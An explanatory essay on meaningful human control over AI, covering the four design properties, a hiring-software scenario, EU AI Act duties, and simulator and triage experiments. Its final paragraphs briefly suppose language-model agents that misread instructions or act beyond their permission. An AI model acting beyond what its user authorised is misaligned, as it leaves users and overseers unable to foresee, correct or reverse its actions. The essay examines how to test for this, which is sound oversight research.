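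Training would not be enough for the manager in the hiring scenario. The employer would also have to allow time for watching recordings and make it acceptable to depart from the AI's list. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count such organisational practices as part of the design. They also want designers to decide which tasks should stay with people because of the values involved, even if an AI could do them.

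Ability can change after the system goes into use. An AI trained on one generation of employees may become less accurate as the job changes, and developers can monitor for this "concept drift" and restrict the AI's authority when they find it. People also adapt their behavior, and the paper gives the example of drivers who speed when they have intelligent steering assistance. The car could then move to a fallback state, a safer mode of operation, or draw the driver's attention back to the road. Without a driver monitor, however, the car in the scenario cannot detect when either is needed. A camera that checked the driver's gaze would detect Robyn reading the news but might not detect the daydreaming.

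Shared control is meant to avoid the sudden handover. The person and the AI perform the task together and continuously, so neither has sole authority. In one form, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has chosen. The driver holds the same wheel, feels what the car is about to do and can push against it. Because the driver never stops steering, they should have less attention to recover in an emergency. The AiTech paper suggests that shared control could be particularly useful where situations can change rapidly beyond what was anticipated in the moral ODD. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) has since compared two steering modes in a simulator.

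Drivers would lose some of the convenience they bought the car for. Joint steering may also make a crash harder to investigate, since the driver and the software together determine the car's path. In hiring, nobody has to react within seconds, so a simpler arrangement might do. A recruiter could assess each recording before seeing the AI's score, then look into the cases where the assessment and the score differ.

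### Forward and backward links

It may be impossible to tell whose decision led to a harmful outcome, even if everyone involved can act on their responsibility and shares compatible representations with the AI. Property 4 therefore requires explicit links between the AI's actions and human decisions. A forward link exists when a person making a morally significant decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if an AI carries it out later. A backward link exists when others can readily trace any outcome of the system to the human decisions that led to it.

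A system can have only forward links, for example when its developers are conscientious but keep no records. It can also have only backward links, as when a company keeps complete records of decisions that its staff made thoughtlessly.

Property 4 may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, as the AiTech paper acknowledges. The original condition required the right understanding from at least one person. Property 4 requires moral understanding from at least all those who make morally significant decisions about the system's design, deployment or use, and it requires that others can inspect the links between those decisions and the system's actions. According to the paper, the stronger version is necessary because tracing would otherwise be hard to check.

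For the backward link, "Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development" recommends that organisations log and report all relevant human decisions, including those about policy. For the forward link, it recommends value hierarchies, which break a broad value down into norms and then into concrete design requirements. In the hiring system, the value might be applicants' control over how they present themselves. A norm under it could be that applicants can correct misunderstandings, and the design requirement could be that they see how the AI interpreted an answer before that answer counts. A developer who wanted to drop that feature to save time would then see which value the decision affected. The hierarchy also helps the backward link if the team keeps it with the reasons for each choice.

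While a system is running, its explanations can remind people of their responsibility. The paper describes an automated car that recognises an accident, slows down and pulls off the road. The car should then remind the driver of the duty to help any victims, because the driver might otherwise think the car has already done everything necessary. In hiring, an explanation should connect what the applicant did in the interview to what competence means in that job.

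### Many hands and many things

Backward links are hard to establish when many people contribute to a decision, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Technologies that affect one another, such as sensors, processors and several AI agents, add the problem of many things. A crash may result from a dirty camera, a misclassified object and a late warning, and different people design and maintain the component behind each failure.

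The authors mention actor-network theory, a method from sociology that traces how people and objects act on one another. In one of its well-known examples, people who install a door closer delegate a small act of politeness to a machine, which shuts the door gently behind those who don't do it themselves. The authors think people should make such transfers deliberately and designers should analyse how they relate to the moral ODD. They also point to attempts to measure a person's causal contribution with information theory, but say these rest on simplifying assumptions that researchers would have to revise for realistic settings.

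In the hiring scenario, many decisions can contribute to one result. Suppose an applicant scores 61 and the pass mark is 65. The employer's reasons for buying the system come from the paper, but the other motives, the numbers and the job titles in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Who decided what | What they should have realised at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic list | The head of personnel let the software exclude everyone below the pass mark. | Nobody would notice a wrong score before it cost someone the job. |
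| Pass mark | The recruitment manager chose 65 because the team had time for 40 further interviews. | The mark measured the team's workload, not the applicants' suitability. |
| Score | The developers chose to infer conscientiousness from facial expressions, words and tone of voice. | Nerves or a speech impairment could lower the score. |
| Training data | The personnel department supplied interviews and evaluations of current employees, and the developers used them as the standard. | The AI would learn the managers' past preferences. |
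| Purchase | The board bought the system to save money and increase diversity. | The savings came partly from removing staff who might have caught mistakes. |

The last column describes the awareness that a forward link requires. A dated record of each decision, with the name and reasons of the person who made it, would supply the backward link. An investigator could then see that a pass mark of 60 would have let this applicant through, and ask the recruitment manager why it was set at 65. But the record would not show why the AI gave the applicant a score of 61, so the developers would have to explain that separately. It also would not show how much each decision contributed to the rejection. The applicant might have passed with the same pass mark and different training data.

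Blaming the recruitment manager alone would also ignore Property 3. The manager had the authority to set the mark but received no explanation of the scores, so could hardly judge what a 65 meant. Some of the responsibility therefore belongs to the board that bought a system without explanations and to the developers who sold it. The applicant, who never sees the score, would have little evidence to support a request for an investigation.

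### Comparable duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains duties that partly overlap with Properties 3 and 4. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, and the European Commission gives a tool that shortlists candidates as an example. Under *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override its results and stop it. *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them, which resembles the requirement that ability should match authority. Employers must also tell applicants about the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Keeping these logs is not enough to meet Property 4, because they need not show who chose the pass mark or why. Under the European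 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A manager with one afternoon to review hundreds of recordings may approve the shortlist despite knowing about the bias.

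## Testing a system against the four properties, and how other researchers received them

The AiTech paper offers only a partial test of whether a system is under meaningful human control. A system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under such control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and more of any of them should improve tracking or tracing. How much is enough depends on the setting, and the paper says people should work that out through a qualitative analysis of each case.

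### Are all four properties necessary?

The first draft, *Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems* (2021), made a stronger claim. In it, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues called the properties "necessary" in a section heading and wrote that a system missing one of them was "surely not" under meaningful human control. In the published version, they dropped "necessary" from the heading, changed "missing" to "completely missing", and wrote that they "deem" the properties necessary "from a design perspective". The revised claim is easier to defend but harder to use as a test. A contract that only forbids an employer to use the hiring software for internal promotions might already satisfy Property 1 to a small degree, so few systems would lack a property completely.

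The draft gives a short argument for the four properties. Designers need a moral ODD to settle whose reasons the system should track (Property 1). Since no team can foresee everything, people also need to understand what the system is doing (Property 2) and be able to change it (Property 3). Tracing also requires that somebody can follow the system's actions back to a person's moral understanding (Property 4).

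This argument shows that each property would help, but not that each is necessary, because the paper doesn't try to rule out other ways of meeting the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose a gardener runs a robot mower in a walled garden, knows how it works and that it could injure a hedgehog, and stays close enough to switch it off. Nobody has written a moral ODD, yet the mower and the gardener together respond to the gardener's reasons, and the outcome can be traced to someone who understands the machine, so both conditions seem to hold without Property 1.

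Property 4 goes beyond the tracing condition so that others can check the links between decisions and outcomes. This raises a similar doubt, because a system could be under control even if nobody could check those links.

This probably matters less in a large organisation. When different people build, buy and use a system, an unwritten understanding like the gardener's is unlikely to last, and a regulator cannot rely on control that nobody can check. The claim of necessity works better as advice to teams building such systems than as a claim about every system.

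### An experiment with silent failures

Testing a system against the properties requires measuring them. George, Suryana and colleagues tried to do this for partially automated driving in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, posted in May 2026. Three of the eight authors (Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov) also co-wrote the AiTech paper, so this was not an independent test.

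The team recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft. Each sat in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a constant 50 km/h on a winding two-lane road, and the drivers had no control over the accelerator or brakes. They had to steer into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic.

In every automated run, the software behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a side collision. It gave no warning, so the driver had to notice the danger and steer away. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system was still in development and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely. They also varied the motorcyclist's position between runs so that drivers could not learn where the failure would occur.

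Each driver first drove manually and then completed eight automated runs, four in each of two steering modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor turned the wheel together. In traded control, the motor stopped steering once the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again when the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three were about Property 2: whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they worked towards the same goal. One was about sufficient control (Property 3), one about feeling responsible (Property 4), and the other two about safety and trust.

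The team left out Property 1 because it had given both steering modes the same moral ODD. The question about responsibility covers only the forward link. The team did not test the backward link, which would have been difficult in this experiment because a driver cannot tell while driving whether an investigator could later identify the decisions that led to a crash.

### What the ratings revealed

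George and colleagues also recorded how people drove and predicted fifteen links between that behaviour and the ratings. Reliable links would be useful because a car can measure steering continuously, without the driver having to keep filling in a questionnaire.

| Rating | Property | What the team expected to go with a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | 3 | Faster reactions, less steering force, fewer steering reversals, a smoother path, more time before a possible collision | Slower reactions went with higher ratings; no significant link for the other four |
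| The car understood me | 2 | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Confirmed for conflict only |
| I understood the car | 2 | Less steering conflict, fewer steering reversals | No significant link |
| Working together | 2 | Less steering conflict, less steering force, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | No significant link |
| Responsible | 4 | More takeovers, greater departure from the software's path | No significant link |

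The one confirmed prediction was that drivers felt less understood the more they and the motor pushed the wheel in opposite directions (β = −0.34, p = 0.001, where β is the slope of the relationship). The link between reaction time and felt control was also significant, but it was the opposite of what was predicted (β = 0.24, p = 0.014).

The team judged each prediction at the 5% level. Fifteen independent tests at that level would have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive. The result for steering conflict would stay significant under a strict correction, which would require p to be below about 0.003, but the result for reaction time would not. The thirteen non-significant results do not rule out real links, because 24 drivers is a small sample. Most of the behavioural measures also covered a whole run, so a serious misunderstanding between driver and car that lasted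 only a few seconds could have gone undetected.

Even the confirmed result is little evidence of whether the car met Property 2. As George and colleagues point out, the car did not understand its drivers, because its software followed a recorded path and did not adapt to them. They suggest that careful tuning might be enough to make drivers feel understood. If so, a manufacturer could perhaps improve the rating by making the motor gentler, without improving the car's representation of the driver.

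The reaction-time result is harder to explain. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late. The team doubts this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. However, the statistical model accounted for the steering mode, so complacency could still explain differences among runs in the same mode. The team also suggests that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may make them feel more in control.

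Either explanation would make the rating a poor guide to safety. Felt control also had no significant link with how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist (β = 0.03, p = 0.62). George and colleagues accept that drivers may feel in control when their actual ability or authority is limited. Drivers in this experiment could not brake, and one participant said that being unable to influence the car's speed reduced their sense of control.

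Shared control performed better than traded control overall. Drivers reacted faster, used less peak force and kept more time between themselves and a collision. They also gave higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together, although the team treats these comparisons as exploratory. The difference in reaction times may come partly from the measurement, since the team identified the driver's first response differently in the two modes. The team also kept both modes simple, and traded control had no audible warning or takeover request.

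Participants rated their responsibility as high in both modes, but this is less reassuring because the experimenters had told them that they remained fully responsible. People can accept a duty without being able to fulfil it, as in the story of Robyn's crash. In the written answers, one driver reported feeling less responsible when shared control forced them into a move, and another when physically disengaged from the wheel in traded control.

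George and colleagues recommend making interventions effortless, showing drivers what the car intends to do and allocating authority clearly. They also suggest that manufacturers could submit such assessments to regulators as part of the safety case for a new car. Submitting the ratings seems premature, because only one of the fifteen predicted links held. An assessment could still include more direct evidence, such as whether drivers avoid the collision, as long as regulators do not accept a feeling of control as a substitute.

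### Measuring tracking, tracing and compliance

Other researchers have measured control without using all four properties. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, focused on tracking. They searched 99 interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which a driver must supervise, for passages that linked a driving task to feelings of safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

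In all 37 instances where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not tracked their reasons. In the 54 where they felt safe, it had tracked them in 41 but not in the other 13. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because they kept a foot near the accelerator and could quickly override the braking. This confidence came from something like Property 3, and measuring tracking alone would not have detected it.

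The perfect match for unsafe situations is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same passage to judge both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings. Someone who complains that a car brakes dangerously almost certainly didn't get the braking they wanted. The researchers also considered only the driver's reasons, so a car that cuts in as its impatient driver wishes would count as tracking, even if people in the next lane objected.

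Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), a team at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared people's feelings of control with what they and an AI actually decided. They asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor during a pandemic. Each participant had to allocate three intensive-care beds and six ward beds among 16 patients and send the rest home. Participants first worked alone, then tried three arrangements in random order. In one, the AI gave advice; in another, the participant assigned some patients to the AI; and in the third, the AI made all the decisions according to instructions prepared beforehand.

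The team distinguished subjective control (how people experienced the process), normative control (whether decisions followed the ethical guidelines) and moral control (whether decisions matched the person's own values). Self-rated control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but compliance with the guidelines did. Compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients, and an AI that decided everything did not do significantly better than people working alone.

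A questionnaire alone could therefore have missed a real difference, though this one was rather indirect. It asked about time pressure, keeping an overview and whether the choices were good, but did not directly ask whether participants felt in control. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure too, because a team may comply without human control. An AI that followed the guidelines perfectly would get full marks even if the doctor paid no attention.

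Their measure of moral control did not work. They asked participants whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, but the answers had no detectable relation to the decisions. The researchers suspect that direct questions did not make people reflect deeply enough. Designers of a moral ODD who rely on a questionnaire about values may therefore miss the reasons people act on when only one bed is left.

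*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) proposes a way to measure traceability in teams where robots identify morally sensitive decisions and leave them to people. The researchers, who consulted a focus group of five experts, would measure people's awareness of the situation and their performance, and interview them after a simulation about the reasons behind the outcome. The interviews could help distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. The focus group did not test the method on a working team.

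All of this work focuses on the person who operates or supervises the system. In AI-based hiring, a recruiter might report plenty of control over the software while an applicant has none, so a test would need to include both people.

### Use and criticism

Other researchers have rarely criticised the four properties directly. They have mostly borrowed from them, developed alternatives or criticised the broader idea of meaningful human control. Much of the work that builds on the properties comes from TU Delft, which opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control in October 2024. The simulator study's eight authors all list the centre as an affiliation. Outside the university, Van den Bosch and colleagues cite the paper's first draft and include Property 4 almost word for word in a list of requirements, but they chose three components of their own to measure control.

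They also cite Robbins's 2023 article *The many meanings of meaningful human control* for the point that control involves more than being able to intervene while a system is running. The experiments, too, have used "meaningful human control" in different senses, for a driver's feeling of control, a car's compliance with its driver's wishes and a triage team's adherence to guidelines. A system could do well on one of these and badly on another.

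Three years after the AiTech paper, Calvert (2025) still found, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, that the concept lacked explicit enough guidelines for safety-critical systems. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft who later co-authored the simulator study, thinks attempts to apply the concept have diverged, and derives nine principles from the literature to bring them together.

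Calvert builds directly on the original conditions by including tracking and tracing among the nine principles. Another principle distinguishes people close to the system's operation, such as drivers, from more distant ones, such as designers and legislators. Under the other six, teams should consider the whole system, use the concept for both design and evaluation, keep updating the system and its users, involve a broad range of people, clarify how people and machines share control, and provide redundancy. Calvert notes that redundancy was missing from the existing theory. In the hiring scenario, it could mean having a second recruiter review some of the rejected applicants.

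The principles cover some things that the four properties do not emphasize, especially what happens after a system goes into use. But like the four properties, they set no threshold for how much control is enough, and Calvert leaves the detailed conditions to people in each field.

Calvert reports that Verdiesen and colleagues, writing about weapons in 2021, argued that meaningful human control focuses on the relationship between an operator and a weapon. They considered this too narrow to close gaps in accountability, and proposed oversight at the technical, social and governmental levels before, during and after a weapon's use. Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the 2018 theory, was one of these colleagues.

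Calvert replies that later work has extended the concept to institutions and governance. The AiTech paper does this in part by addressing organisational practices and records of policy decisions. But it does not propose a body to read those records or act on them, so the objection still has some force against the four properties.

Another objection is that human control may make a system worse. In 2019 Cummings argued, in Calvert's summary, that people make mistakes when they work with automation and that machines already outperform them at some tasks. She proposed certifying such systems instead. Calvert answers that the certifier is also a person exercising control, only from a greater distance. This is a fair reply for the tracing condition, but it doesn't settle whether a driver should be able to override a car that has detected a cyclist the driver cannot see. The simulator study could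 not answer that question, because its designers made the software fail and relied on the human to do better. George and colleagues leave the reverse case to future research.

The experiments also did not include agents built from language models, which may carry out a long task after a short instruction. The closest comparison is the triage arrangement in which the AI decided everything according to prior instructions. Participants found that arrangement less morally burdensome, and its decisions followed the guidelines less often than those in the two arrangements where participants stayed involved. The comparison is loose because the triage AI scored patients by a fixed rule, while a language model may interpret an instruction in a way its user did not foresee.

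Steering conflict has no obvious equivalent when an agent works while its user is away. One could instead test whether the user can predict what the agent will do, whether it stops when it reaches the limits of its permission, and whether the user has time to reverse an action before it causes harm. A log of instructions and actions would help with the backward link, but it would not show whether the person who gave an instruction understood what they were authorising.
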